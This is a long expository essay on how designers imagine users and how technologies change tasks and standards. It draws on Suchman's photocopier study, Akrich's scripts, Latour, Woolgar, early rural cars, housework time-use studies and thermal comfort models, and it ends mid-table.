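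The program first asked users about their originals and the copies they wanted. It used their answers to fill in a job specification, then selected a stored plan that matched and gave users the instructions from that plan. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was following the plan, so the program could interpret each action by its place in the plan.

It could detect only a few actions, such as loading a tray, closing a cover or selecting text on the screen. The last instruction in each display therefore called for one of these actions, which triggered the next display. To choose an instruction, the program started at the last step of the plan and worked backwards until it found a condition that the user had not yet met. This let it skip steps that someone repeating a job had already completed.

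The inference failed when a detectable action did not mean what the designers had assumed. A display could contain several instructions, but the program registered only the effect of the last. If a user misread an earlier one, the program moved on anyway, and the new display seemed to confirm that everything had gone well. For example, closing the cover counted as evidence that there was a document underneath, so a user who had put the wrong page there would get the same response as one who had put the right page. Suchman called this a garden path, because the user continues in error without noticing and the machine does not detect it. In the opposite case, a false alarm, users think something has gone wrong when it has not. This can happen when an instruction reappears for the next page and looks like an instruction to redo the previous one.

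Such errors are harder to catch because people tend to find intentions behind whatever they are told. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found coherent advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had changed his mind or had a deeper purpose. The copier's users likewise had reason to treat each new display as a considered reply to what they had just done.

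Suchman concluded that the designers had confused plans with actions. In her view, a plan is a resource that people use to prepare for action, get their bearings during it and explain it afterwards, rather than the cause of the steps they take. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see the terrain too. The copier's program had a plan, but could detect what was happening only through a handful of sensors. Its design also included assumptions about its user, an example of what the sociologist Madeleine Akrich calls a script.

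Suchman's argument is more about plans than goals. She first contrasts European navigators, who chart a course and try to stay on it, with navigators from Truk in Micronesia, who steer by wind, waves and stars. The Trukese navigators cannot describe their course in advance, but they can point to their destination at any moment. Likewise, someone at the copier may want five copies throughout and still have no plan for making them. Suchman does write of an action's "developing purpose", which suggests that purposes also take shape along the way, but the copier study is much weaker evidence for this than for her claim that designers cannot deduce what people will do from what they want.

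### Vera and Simon's reply

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had worked with Newell to develop the theory of problem solving behind GOMS. In *Situated Action* (1993), he and the psychologist Alonso Vera defend plans, arguing that Suchman attacked too crude a notion of them. In their view, a plan is a strategy that uses current information to determine each action, and it need not fix a sequence of steps in advance.

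Suchman gives the example of a canoeist who may plan a route through rapids beforehand but abandons it once in the water and relies on skill. Vera and Simon reply that a person likely to abandon the route would be foolish to set out, and that a good plan includes ways of recovering from deviations. They add that stunt performers often say 99% of their work is planning. They agree with Suchman that interface designers should study how people actually use computers, but think these studies should complement models of thinking rather than replace them.

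Their definition makes plans much easier to defend, partly because it covers the kind of adjustment that Suchman thought plans left out. But the photocopier's help program also fits the definition. It checked the state of the machine before choosing each instruction, as a strategy in their sense should, and it still failed to follow what people were doing because it could detect so little. With more sensors, the program could have detected some of the errors, such as an empty glass under a closed cover, but not whether someone who opened the cover again was correcting a mistake or had decided to copy something else.

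### Designing without final goals

Simon defended plans but doubted that designers could know people's goals far in advance. In a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* on planning for whole societies, he discusses how to design without final goals. Earlier in the book, though, he defines design as devising ways of "changing existing situations into preferred ones" (quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Herbert Simon*, 2013), which seems to imply that the preference comes first.

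Simon's main reason was that people have limited foresight. According to *Designing the Evolving Artifact*, reading notes on that chapter, he thought final goals were inconsistent with people's limited ability to foretell or determine the future. He also wrote that new experiences of music, painting or wine are almost certain to change the criteria by which people choose. Stigler and Becker had explained the music lover's growing devotion by greater skill and constant tastes, whereas Simon described much the same experience as a change in standards.

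Simon compared long projects to painting in oils. Each patch of colour changes the picture, which gives the painter new ideas about what to attempt next. On this view, a goal is partly a way to get started, and designers should judge an early stage of a project by what it makes possible as well as by what it achieves. Simon advised them to leave their successors as many alternatives as they can and to avoid irreversible commitments.

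*Social Planning*, a set of university course notes on the same chapter, applies this to the Denver Public Library. The final design competition took place in 1991, construction ended in 1995, and the building was supposed to need no major changes for 15 years, so its architects had to provide for readers in 2010. They could not have learned what those readers would want by asking readers in 1991, who had almost no experience of the web. The notes also stress Simon's point that the people being planned for are designers too, and will use the result to pursue their own goals.

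Keeping alternatives open has drawbacks, however, and designers can't judge a design only by how many alternatives it allows. Movable walls allow thousands of floor plans, but they help little if readers turn out to need electrical sockets. Architects who follow Simon's advice still have to guess which kinds of change are likely.

James March, an organisational theorist who had worked with Simon, objected more directly to the idea that purposes come before actions. In *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971), he argued that people should sometimes treat their goals as hypotheses and act in ways those goals do not justify, in order to discover better ones. He observed that adults already accept this for children, because they encourage children to do things they do not yet want to do. The philosopher John Dewey had held a similar view of ends. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026)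 summarises them as provisional aims that people adjust in response to what happens.

If March is right, a designer who supports only the goals users can state will deprive them of some experiences that lead to new goals. But a goal acquired by acting is not always an improvement. Someone who tries a slot machine out of curiosity, for example, may end up wanting to play every night. People who follow March's advice therefore still have to decide afterwards which of their new goals to keep.

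### Tools that create tasks

The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who led the laboratory that invented the computer mouse, applied similar thinking to tools. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a trained person, together with that person's language, methods and tools, as a single system in which a change to one part alters the others. One example was an imaginary writing machine that made it easy to rearrange old text. He expected it to speed up typing and also to let writers compose in a new way, by quickly writing a rough draft and combining it with passages from earlier ones. He later described people's practices and their tools as evolving together.

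Word processors changed the task that Card and colleagues timed. Copying corrections from a marked-up printout made sense when one person wrote and another typed. Once writers edited on the screen themselves, they moved phrases to see how a sentence would read, and often moved them back. The 14.38-second figure might still be accurate for each move, but a writer trying out a sentence has no list of corrections to finish.

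John Carroll, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and his colleagues Wendy Kellogg and Mary Beth Rosson turned this observation into a general account of design. In *The Task-Artifact Cycle* (1991), they argued that people's existing tasks set the requirements for a new product, but that using the product changes those tasks and creates new ones, which set the requirements for the next product.

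Spreadsheets illustrate the cycle. People had recalculated budgets and other tables on paper with a calculator. VisiCalc, released in 1979, recalculated a whole table whenever someone changed a number, so its users began to test one assumption after another. They then had many more results to compare and present, and in 1983 Lotus 1-2-3 combined a spreadsheet with charts.

A task model can correctly predict the time needed for one budget and still mislead a company about the total time spent on budgeting. Suppose a monthly budget takes two hours by hand and four minutes with a spreadsheet. The company expects to save almost two hours a month, but if its manager now asks for 30 versions instead of one, the work takes two hours again. The manager may have the same goal as before, such as not running out of money, and a better means of pursuing it. Or managers may come to think it careless to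 decide anything without seeing 30 versions, which would mean their standard for a responsible decision has changed. The task-artifact cycle covers both possibilities but does not distinguish between them.

Carroll and Rosson recommended that designers write short stories about people using a product before anyone builds it, and list the good and bad effects each feature might have. Designers then have specific expectations to check once people start using the product. Carroll and Rosson did not think that designers could escape the cycle by analysing the original task more thoroughly.

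## The user imagined by the designer and built into the product

The short stories that Carroll and Rosson recommended need a main character who wants something from the product and knows certain things about it. Designers who don't write stories still imagine such a person. Sociologists of technology call this imagined person a user representation, and they have traced how it shapes the design of plugs, switches and springs, which then affect people who never met the designer.

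### Akrich's script

Akrich set out her idea of the script in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argues that designers attribute tastes, skills, motives and political prejudices to their future users, and assume that morality, science and the economy will develop in certain ways. Much of their work is building these predictions into the object. She calls the result a script because, like a film script, it lays down the roles, the setting and the action. Users may refuse these roles or invent others.

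Some tools have scripts that are easy to read. Akrich mentions a two-handled Angolan hoe made for women who carry children on their backs, and a labourer's stake that takes two people to drive in, so its maker must have expected people to work together. In most products, the designers' assumptions are harder to find. Akrich looks for them by comparing the user the designers had in mind with the people who actually have the product, and noting mismatches. These are clear when a product moves to a country far from the designers' own.

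### A lighting kit for a docile user

One of Akrich's cases is a solar lighting kit for developing countries. A French government agency wanted to promote new sources of energy and help French makers of photoelectric cells find a market, and its informants said all these countries needed lighting. When the designers described the kit to her in France, it sounded simple: a panel, a storage battery and a lamp.

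The designers wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances. They imagined users who wanted light but might damage the equipment if they could get at it. Each technical choice made sense for such users or saved power, but each caused problems in Africa.

| Choice | Designers' reason | What happened in use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct current | A transformer would use up much of the power | The contractor banned local electricians, who knew only alternating current and might connect the poles the wrong way round |
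| Short wires of fixed length | Longer wires would reduce performance | The kit was hard to fit into rooms of different sizes |
| Non-standard plugs | People could not tamper with the connections | Nobody could easily lengthen the wires |
| Watertight batteries | People could not interfere with them, and they needed little maintenance | Markets outside the capital did not sell replacements |
| No separate switch | A switch would give people a way into the circuit | The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach |

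The contractor promised to come twice a year to repair faulty kits. People who were used to looking after batteries asked when they should add water to the kit's batteries. Akrich concludes that the kit suited only a docile user and also shut out the technicians and traders who might have kept it working. The designers had little reason to notice, because their customers were the agency that donated the kits and the governments that received them. Akrich herself had not seen why the plugs mattered before she left Paris. She does not report how many kits broke down or went unused, so her study is better evidence of how the assumptions got into the kit than of how much harm they did.

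Designers of solar kits also had to protect the equipment from its owners' habits. Running a battery too low shortens its life, and overcharging it can ruin the photoelectric cells. The designers could have supplied a meter and let people plan their consumption, but they did not believe that anyone would forgo electricity they wanted now to protect the battery. A larger system was another option, but it would have cost more. They therefore fitted a device that cut off the current when the charge fell too low. In French Polynesia, the power went off while people were watching television, and they telephoned the electrician every time. Tired of evening repairs, he installed a fused circuit alongside the device so that his customers could bypass it and call him the next morning.

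### Norms handed to doors and seat belts

The cut-off device was an attempt to enforce good behaviour. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) argues that people often give this kind of work to objects. One of his examples is the door of a building in Paris, which visitors tend to leave open in winter. The building's managers could try to train every visitor to close it. They could hire a porter, which leaves only one person to train, but he costs money and may fall asleep. They could also fit a spring that closes the door automatically.

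A strong spring shuts the door every time but slams it, so visitors have to walk through quickly and keep their distance from the person in front. Strangers who haven't learned to do this get bloody noses. A hydraulic piston solves the problem by storing the energy of each push and closing the door slowly, although its designers still assume that visitors are strong enough to push against it. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on people "prescription".

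His other example is his car, which flashed a light and sounded an alarm if he did not fasten his seat belt. He usually gave in after ten seconds, but one morning, in a bad mood, he decided to drive without the belt and lasted twenty. He then imagines a contest with the engineers. They connect the belt to the ignition, he has a garage disconnect it, and they respond with a belt that wraps itself around the driver when the door closes. Drivers would then wear belts whether or not they agreed that they should.

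Latour concludes that sociologists who wonder what makes people behave well have overlooked a large amount of morality located in machines. Calling this morality stretches the word, because legislators, engineers and other drivers expect people to wear seat belts, and the alarm makes it unpleasant to ignore that expectation. On the morning he describes, Latour wore the belt but still wished he didn't have to, so the alarm had changed his behavior but not his preference. Years of alarms might change the preference too, which someone could test by watching whether he wore a belt in an old car without an alarm.

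### Configuring the user at a computer company

The sociologist Steve Woolgar spent 18 months at a firm that made microcomputers, mainly for education, and was still working out who its users were. He worked as a project manager's assistant while the firm developed a new range. In a chapter of Law's *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), he describes the whole project as a struggle to "configure" the user, meaning to define who users are and to enable and constrain what they can do.

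Departments disagreed about who understood users. Technical support staff, who dealt with complaints, passed on stories such as one about a school that left its computer in the box for up to four months because everyone was too scared to unpack it. A technical writer asked the marketing department who the target market was and found that it had no list. One view in engineering was that users could only suggest combinations of what already existed, so the managing director's vision was a better guide. The company hoped to sell to primary schools, universities, businesses and government offices, yet its staff kept talking about "the user". Woolgar thinks the singular helped them contrast outsiders with insiders and accuse other departments of not understanding the outsiders.

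The company needed novices to test the machine and its manuals. Secrecy ruled out students from the local polytechnic, so the testers chose two night-shift workers from the factory, a technical writer, a psychologist working there temporarily and the head of the section that ran the trials. The sixth subject was Woolgar, although a colleague had earlier scolded him for thinking that anyone in the company could see the machine as a user would. The trials took place in the sitting room of a Victorian house, with coffee, a television and bookshelves to make it feel ordinary.

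To judge whether subjects had completed a task as a real user would, the testers also had to decide what a real user was like. One tester told a subject that she would know the machine had Windows, because "That's one reason you'd buy it!" A subject called Ruth had to connect a printer. She kept checking the instructions against the sockets, couldn't find where the plug went, and called herself "extremely thick". The observers took turns to look, and eventually one of them realised that the lead was for an older range of computers and could not fit.

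Until that moment it was unclear whether Ruth or the machine had failed. If the lead had fitted a socket she had overlooked, her confusion would have counted as a finding about users or about the manual. The testers were deciding who the user was during a trial that was supposed to check the machine against that user. Later research suggests that subjects also help define the user. *Into the wild*, a study of how researchers run field trials of new systems, documents participants adjusting their behaviour to fit what the investigators expect.

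It is harder to say how far the trials shaped the finished computer. The testers passed problems on by word of mouth and never wrote up their results in a final form. When a subject could not understand a diagram, for example, a technical writer redrew it. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use Woolgar's chapter to argue that research on innovation should link a series of studies rather than rely on snapshots of single settings. *Reconfiguring the user*, which draws on observation of a software method with extensive user involvement, adds that users also configure designers, as do the organisations that designers work for.

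### Where designers get their picture of the user

Akrich later divided designers' techniques for representing users into explicit and implicit ones, as Fischer, Östlund and Peine (2020) explain in *Of robots and humans*. Explicit techniques, such as market surveys and customer tests, gather information from users. Implicit techniques rely instead on an expert, an existing product or the designer's own experience to stand in for users.

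Market research can give very different pictures of the same people. In Burkina Faso, Akrich found two teams estimating how large each town's electricity network should be. The economists asked potential subscribers what they would pay, imagining them as customers weighing up a price. The technical team mapped the towns, noted which houses were large or permanent, and planned to serve permanent buildings and government facilities, in effect imagining that anyone with a solid house would want electricity. Its maps implied a far larger network than the economists' survey did.

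Designers differ in how much they consult users. For *Designing Users*, Kadanoff (2014) interviewed 30 product designers and observed professional meetings and usability tests. Contact between designers and users was common, although earlier sociology had portrayed designers as working alone. The designers described their work in terms of either rationality or creativity, and their opinions of Apple divided along the same lines. Those who stressed creativity tended to gather less direct feedback, which gave users fewer chances to influence the product.

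Many teams condense what they know about users into personas. A persona is an invented individual, with a name, a job and goals, who stands for a group of users. The software designer Alan Cooper, who popularised personas in the late 1990s, complained that "the user" was an elastic phrase that programmers could stretch to justify whatever they wanted to build. This is harder to do with a specific persona, such as Margaret, a primary-school teacher who is nervous of computers. Her value depends on the team's research. If the team interviewed twenty teachers, Margaret is a summary of them, but if it interviewed nobody, she is a guess.

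Designers may rely on a picture of users they already have, even when they have good information. Fischer and colleagues cite a study by Louis Neven of a companion robot for older people, in which stereotypes about age influenced the design more than information from test users did. Fischer and colleagues also made 19 visits to two robot laboratories over six months. In one laboratory, engineers were designing a talking robot head for older people. In the other, engineers weren't explicitly concerned with users but still formed images of them during their daily work. Fischer and colleagues therefore think that engineering work itself produces some of these images, so better surveys alone would not replace them.

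### The Digital City

Akrich used the term "I-methodology" for designers' practice of taking themselves as typical users. Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra (2004), in *Configuring the User as Everybody*, studied early online platforms whose designers did this, often without realising it. The best known is Amsterdam's Digital City, which opened in January 1994 as a ten-week experiment. Its founders wanted to stimulate political discussion and bring the Internet to a wider public. People collected their e-mail at a virtual post office and entered the Internet through a virtual central station. The founders offered free e-mail accounts and put public terminals around Amsterdam, including one in an old people's home.

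More than 3,500 people joined the Digital City of Amsterdam within a week. In a survey that April, a third of users had little or no experience of computer networks, but only 9% were women. Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, in *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, interviewed the founders to find out how a project meant for everybody had attracted such a narrow group.

The project proposal promised that even "computer illiterates" could take part. The founders started with a simple menu program that ordinary people could use, but they did not want to offer a cut-down Internet, so the main programmer, Félipe Rodriguez, added about six other software packages. As a result, the same key did different things in different parts of the city. Rodriguez had played with computers since childhood and enjoyed discovering what the Internet could do, and he thought users should discover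 it in the same way. He laughed when the interviewer asked what users had wanted, and said the founders had built the system because they thought the Internet was important. Another founder wrote the manual by noting down what he had taught himself. In it, he assured readers that the basic actions were fairly easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before.

By then, "everybody" in practice meant everybody who had used a computer. Rommes and colleagues argue that this favoured men, who were more likely to own computers and to learn by trial and error. We can't tell from the 9% figure how much the design contributed, because men's greater access to computers would have produced a gap under any design, and nobody tested a simpler version. The interviews are stronger evidence, because the founders themselves said they had worked from their own tastes. The project's leader, Marleen Stikker,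 did so too, so this wasn't only a habit of male programmers. She had started the project partly because the men she met on American-style community networks were "not my kind of people", and she wanted to make the Internet attractive to her own kind of people.

### Farmers and the early car

The main objection to research of this kind is that it can make designers look more powerful than they are, because users often ignore the designer's picture of them and sometimes change the product. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) argues this using the history of the car in the rural United States.

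Many farmers hated the first cars, which frightened horses and killed chickens. They called cars "devil wagons", and in 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. But some farmers were already buying cars and using them in ways that few manufacturers had planned. In 1903 a Kansas farmer, George Schmidt, advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up the back axle and run a belt from a wheel to a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Others powered washing machines and cream separators, or used cars as tractors and snowmobiles. One farmer in Maine used his car for so many jobs that tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery.

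In 1906 the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven car makers about the practice. Six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential gear, and the seventh, REO, was more equivocal. Ford was friendlier to the idea, and for years its magazines ran stories about farmers who used the Model T for chores. Other companies began to sell kits for taking power safely from a car. The *Rural New Yorker* had long told its readers to buy a separate engine, but in 1919 it recommended these kits. Kline and Pinch describe this as "interpretative flexibility", in which different groups can give the same object different meanings even after its basic design has settled.

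This is a good objection to the view that a script determines what people do. It has less force against Akrich, who says that users may reject their roles, and whose Polynesian electrician did much the same as Schmidt. The two cases also suggest that users' ability to do this depends on their mechanical skill and their access to the machinery. The farmers had plenty of both, whereas the designers of the lighting kit had deliberately kept people out of it.

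Farm people also differed in skill and opportunity. Kline and Pinch found that the people who adapted cars were overwhelmingly men. The only exception they found was a woman farmer who used her car to pull a hay rake. A photograph from about 1930 shows a Kansas farmer who has jacked up a Model T to power a washing machine, while his daughter does the washing.

Users can also resist by doing less than designers hoped. *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity* (Kline, 2002) reports that when the US government promoted rural electrification before the Second World War, many farm people bought only some of the recommended appliances and did not use them as prescribed.

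### Resisting a script and changing one's ends

These cases show that people can refuse the role a designer has written for them, but they do little to show that technology changes people's ends. Corn needed shelling before there were cars, and Schmidt recommended the belt as a way to save money. The television viewers in Polynesia wanted to see the rest of their programme. In both cases people resisted the script because their ends had stayed the same and the designers had not provided for those ends.

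People can also accept a new role without adopting new goals. In the Ivory Coast, villages traditionally owned land collectively, and elders allocated it according to need. The authorities would electrify a village only if its land was permanently divided into public land and individual plots, so villagers had to take on the role of private owners. Akrich explains that they wanted electricity and could also hope for better teachers, an improved health service and more development projects. They accepted private ownership as a means to these things. Their grandchildren might come to think it right in itself, which would be a change of values, but her study does not cover a long enough period to show this.

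Harbers (2005), in *Inside the Politics of Technology*, makes the stronger claim that science and technology actively shape people's goals. Mediation theory, which builds on the idea of scripts, tries to explain how. The rural car is a useful test of this claim because some things changed a great deal and others hardly at all. Kline and Pinch found that ideas about men's and women's work were fairly stable. They cite a 1919 letter about a farm woman in Ohio who left dinner in an insulated cooker, drove 41 miles to see her daughter in Cleveland, went shopping, and was home in time to serve a late supper. The car let her travel further and expand her egg round, but she still had to serve supper. Historians disagree about whether cars made farm women more independent or reinforced their traditional roles.

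Between 1920 and 1940 the car brought larger towns, schools and churches within reach of farm families, and they travelled further. Perhaps families had always wanted a bigger school or a better sermon, and could now get to one. Or perhaps regular trips to town raised their standards, so that a one-room school no longer seemed good enough. Both explanations predict the same journeys, but they differ on whether a family whose car broke down for a year would have been content to go back to the local school and church. As people travelled further, though, many of those schools and churches disappeared, so families could not go back to them even if they wanted to.

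## How household technology changed standards of cleanliness and comfort

Clean clothes and comfortable rooms are a better test than the rural car because researchers have measured both for much of the past century. They have asked housewives to keep diaries of their work and people in laboratories and offices to report how warm they feel. If washing machines and air conditioning changed what people wanted, these records might show it.

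### More machines, the same hours

In the 1920s, home economists persuaded thousands of American housewives, many of them on farms, to record everything they did for seven days. The National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies* quotes one of the researchers, Hildegarde Kneeland, who reported an average of slightly over 51 hours of housework a week and questioned how this could be called part-time work.

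In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared these diaries with a national survey from 1965. She found that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had 50 years earlier, although homes had acquired electricity, running water and many appliances in between. The average she reported for 1920 to 1970 was 53 hours a week. Even within the early diaries, women with modern conveniences worked as long as women without them.

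*The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) examines the magazines that middle-class American wives read between the world wars. A 1929 survey of 100 Ford employees found electric irons in 98 of their homes and washing machines in 49. But early washing machines saved more effort than time, because someone had to stop and start them and put the clothes through a wringer.

Meanwhile, households were losing the people who had helped with the housework. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants in the United States fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. Unmarried daughters and aunts, who had worked unpaid, found jobs in town. Two wives in Muncie, Indiana, told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

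Housewives also took on new tasks. Cowan describes mothers who had fewer children than their own mothers but did things for them that the previous generation would never have considered, such as sterilising bottles, weighing babies every day and driving children to dancing lessons. Housewives also had to learn to shop for clothes and towels, which the previous generation had not usually bought.

Cowan thought standards of cleanliness had risen. Families probably changed their sheets and underwear more often, and men's shirts no longer had replaceable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed. Before the First World War, magazines had treated housework as a chore to get through until the family could find a servant. In the 1920s they presented it as an expression of love, and portrayed mothers as guilty if their children went to school in scuffed shoes.

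Cowan called the rise in standards likely but impossible to prove, since few people record how often they change their sheets. She also acknowledged that the guilt in the magazines might reflect new advertising techniques more than a change in readers. Her evidence for the loss of servants is therefore much stronger than her evidence for a change in what women wanted.

### Later studies of the diaries

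Some economists thought Vanek and Cowan were wrong about the hours. Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' work had fallen by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, traced part of this estimate to a misread table in a study of 60 Pennsylvania families. Lebergott had used the whole household's 102 hours a week, including hired help, instead of the housewife's 56.

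Ramey then adjusted the early diaries to represent the whole country. She estimated that married women without jobs did 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 51.8 in 1965, and that changes in education and in the number and ages of children could account for the entire fall. She extrapolated the 1900 figure by applying patterns from 1920s diaries to the families of 1900, which assumes that changes in household equipment made no difference. The comparison between the 1920s and 1965 is firmer because there are diaries from both periods.

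| Hours a week | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning the house and grounds | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Care of clothing | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Care of children and adults | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Cowan believed that women spent more time on laundry because standards had risen. Washing time might have gone up even though total time spent on clothing care fell, because that category also includes sewing and mending, which families could increasingly avoid by buying clothes.

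Whether housework declined also depends on what counts as housework. Time spent on cooking, cleaning and clothing care fell by about a fifth, from 40.7 hours to 32.9, but increases in shopping, management and travel offset most of that drop. A drive to the supermarket counts toward the total, although it has little to do with standards of cleanliness.

In *Housework now takes much less time* (2016), Gershuny and Harms set out to refute Vanek's claim using many of the original diaries, which had survived in the US National Archives. They compared rural women's time over 85 years, including a steep fall in housework that came too late for Vanek's data. By Ramey's estimates, married women without jobs did eight hours less housework a week in 1975 than in 1965, with the largest reductions in cooking and clothing care. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more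 time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had, but also mentions the women's movement and the contraceptive pill as possible causes.

Vanek and Cowan were therefore probably right that women's hours of housework barely changed while the main appliances spread, though it would be wrong to conclude that housework never declines. Their finding also leaves open what women were producing in those hours.

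### Cheaper washing or higher standards

A hypothetical family washes four loads of laundry a week by hand, at two hours per load. A machine cuts the time to one hour per load, and the family starts washing eight loads. The housewife still spends eight hours on laundry, but everyone wears clean shirts twice as often. Stigler and Becker would say that the family's tastes stayed the same and that it washed more because each load took less time. A commentary in The American Prospect similarly suggests that in the early 1900s a lot of housework didn't get done, especially in poorer homes, and that appliances let people do more cleaning in the same time.

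Ramey reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model of a household whose tastes are fixed. Whether cheaper appliances reduce its housework depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily appliances can replace time. If the elasticity is above 1, the household moves hours from housework to paid work when appliances get cheaper. If it is exactly 1, the balance does not change, and if it is below 1, the household spends more hours on housework. Ramey's rough estimate for the 20th century is 0.8. In this model, women could buy washing machines and still spend as long on housework as before without any change in their tastes.

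Families without a washing machine could help show whether people washed more because washing got easier or because their standards rose. If these families also started changing their sheets twice as often, easier washing could not be the reason. But the diaries recorded hours of housework, not how often families changed their sheets. In a study of small towns in Mississippi in 1943, Dorothy Dickins found that black and white homemakers both spent around 53 hours a week on housework, although only 2 of the 39 poorest black families had a kitchen sink. The same hours must have produced very different results in different homes.

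The economic historian Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, attributes the increase in housework to new knowledge about health, an explanation that does not depend on machines. From the late 19th century, people learned that germs cause disease and that diet affects health, so an hour of cleaning or cooking seemed to do more good than before. In his model, families choose how much housework to do based on how much they believe it improves their health. If they overestimate the benefit, they clean too much and neglect other things they would enjoy.

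This is a change of belief, like that of the parents who turned down the heating on a nurse's advice. Mothers already wanted healthy children. But Mokyr also notes that people may want a clean home because they enjoy it or because it brings social status, and that these motives are hard to separate. A woman who scrubs the sink only to prevent typhoid would stop if she learned that scrubbing made no difference, but if she would carry on because visitors might think badly of her, she is following a norm.

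What people mean by cleanliness may also have changed. Shove (2003), in *Comfort Cleanliness and Convenience*, asks whether laundering standards rose or whether people came to expect something different from laundering. Households that once boiled their linen now wash clothes more often and at lower temperatures. Washing a shirt at 30°C after each wearing leaves it smelling fresher than boiling it once a week, but kills fewer germs. Whether standards appear to have risen or fallen may therefore depend on whether they are measured by the number of washes or the temperature of the water.

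### Fanger's equation for comfort

Indoor temperature is easier to measure than cleanliness, and the theory of which temperatures people find comfortable is much more exact. The Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger published its most influential version in 1970. He reasoned that people feel comfortable when their bodies lose heat as fast as they produce it, without much sweating or chilling of the skin. If so, an engineer could calculate how warm a group of people would feel without asking them.

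The calculation has six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two are the occupants' clothing and their activity. The result is the predicted mean vote, or PMV, which estimates the average answer that a large group would give on this scale:

| −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
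| cold | cool | slightly cool | neutral | slightly warm | warm | hot |

The formula is

PMV = (0.303 × exp(−0.036*M*) + 0.028) × *L*,

where *M* is the heat the body produces, in watts per square metre of skin. *L* is the thermal load, the difference between the heat that people produce and the heat they would lose to the room if their skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. For office work, *M* is about 70 and the part in brackets comes to 0.052. A surplus of 10 watts per square metre therefore raises the average vote by about half a point.

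Fanger obtained the numbers from experiments in climate chambers, rooms where researchers can control all the conditions. Students in standard clothing spent three hours in a chamber and reported how warm they felt. Fanger also estimated the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied at each average vote: 5% at 0, about 10% at ±0.5, and about 20% at ±0.85. Some people would therefore be dissatisfied at any temperature, but the formula predicts the same average vote everywhere for people who wear the same clothes and do the same work in the same conditions. A group of office workers in Singapore, for example, should give the same average vote as a similar group in Copenhagen.

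Fanger tested this assumption by letting people control the chamber's temperature themselves. *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference* (de Dear and Brager, 1998) describes the results. Winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom and long-term inhabitants of the tropics all chose about the same temperature as control groups. De Dear later repeated the tropical experiment in Singapore with similar results. In a study in New Haven, Connecticut, people preferred a warmer room after a heat wave than before it when they were exercising, but not when they were resting.

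These experiments are good evidence that living in a hot country does little to change how the resting body responds to temperature. They are weaker evidence about what people want from an office, because the participants could not open a window or change their clothes, and had no reason to expect a laboratory to feel like their workplace.

### The adaptive model

De Dear and Brager therefore studied people at work. They collected nearly 21,000 sets of observations from 160 office buildings on four continents, in cities from Bangkok to Ottawa. For each set, researchers had asked someone how warm they felt and measured the surrounding conditions at the same time.

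Brager and de Dear (2000), in *A Standard for Natural Ventilation*, compared buildings with central air conditioning with buildings where people could open the windows. They fitted a line to the average votes in each group, where *T* is the indoor temperature in °C:

air-conditioned: vote = 0.51*T* − 11.96

naturally ventilated: vote = 0.27*T* − 6.65.

At 27°C, the first line gives a vote of 1.8, close to "warm", and the second gives 0.6, between "neutral" and "slightly warm". People in air-conditioned buildings were about twice as sensitive to each degree of change.

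The temperature that people found comfortable also rose with the outdoor temperature, more than twice as steeply in naturally ventilated buildings as in air-conditioned ones. Fanger's formula predicted comfort very well in the air-conditioned buildings, but in the naturally ventilated ones it predicted only about half of the rise, the half due to lighter clothes and more air movement. Brager and de Dear attribute most of the rest to psychology, particularly the more relaxed expectations of people who were used to variable temperatures and felt some control over them.

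They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not measure expectations directly. If the cause is control, and people tolerate 27°C because they could open a window, then giving office workers a window should make them more tolerant at once, without changing what they want. If the cause is expectation, and years of steady temperatures have made office workers fussier, a window will help less. The studies compared different people in different buildings, so they cannot show how people's comfort changes when they move from one kind of building to the other.

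The votes also raise a problem for Fanger's choice of zero, meaning neither warm nor cool, as the target. In air-conditioned buildings, people in hot climates preferred to be slightly cooler than neutral, and people in cold climates slightly warmer, by up to 1°C.

### A comfortable temperature for a cool month and a hot one

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, adopted the adaptive model in this form:

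comfortable indoor temperature = 0.31 × average outdoor temperature + 17.8.

In a cool month with average daily lows of 7°C and highs of 17°C, the outdoor average is 12°C, so the comfortable indoor temperature is 0.31 × 12 + 17.8 = 21.5°C. In a hot month with lows of 25°C and highs of 35°C, the outdoor average is 30°C and the comfortable indoor temperature is 27.1°C. About 80% of people should find a room acceptable if it is within 3.5°C of the comfortable temperature.

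The international standard ISO 7730 uses Fanger's formula. For a typical office, the standard's middle quality category allows 20–24°C when people wear winter clothing and 23–26°C when they wear summer clothing.

| | Cool month | Hot month |
|---|---|---|
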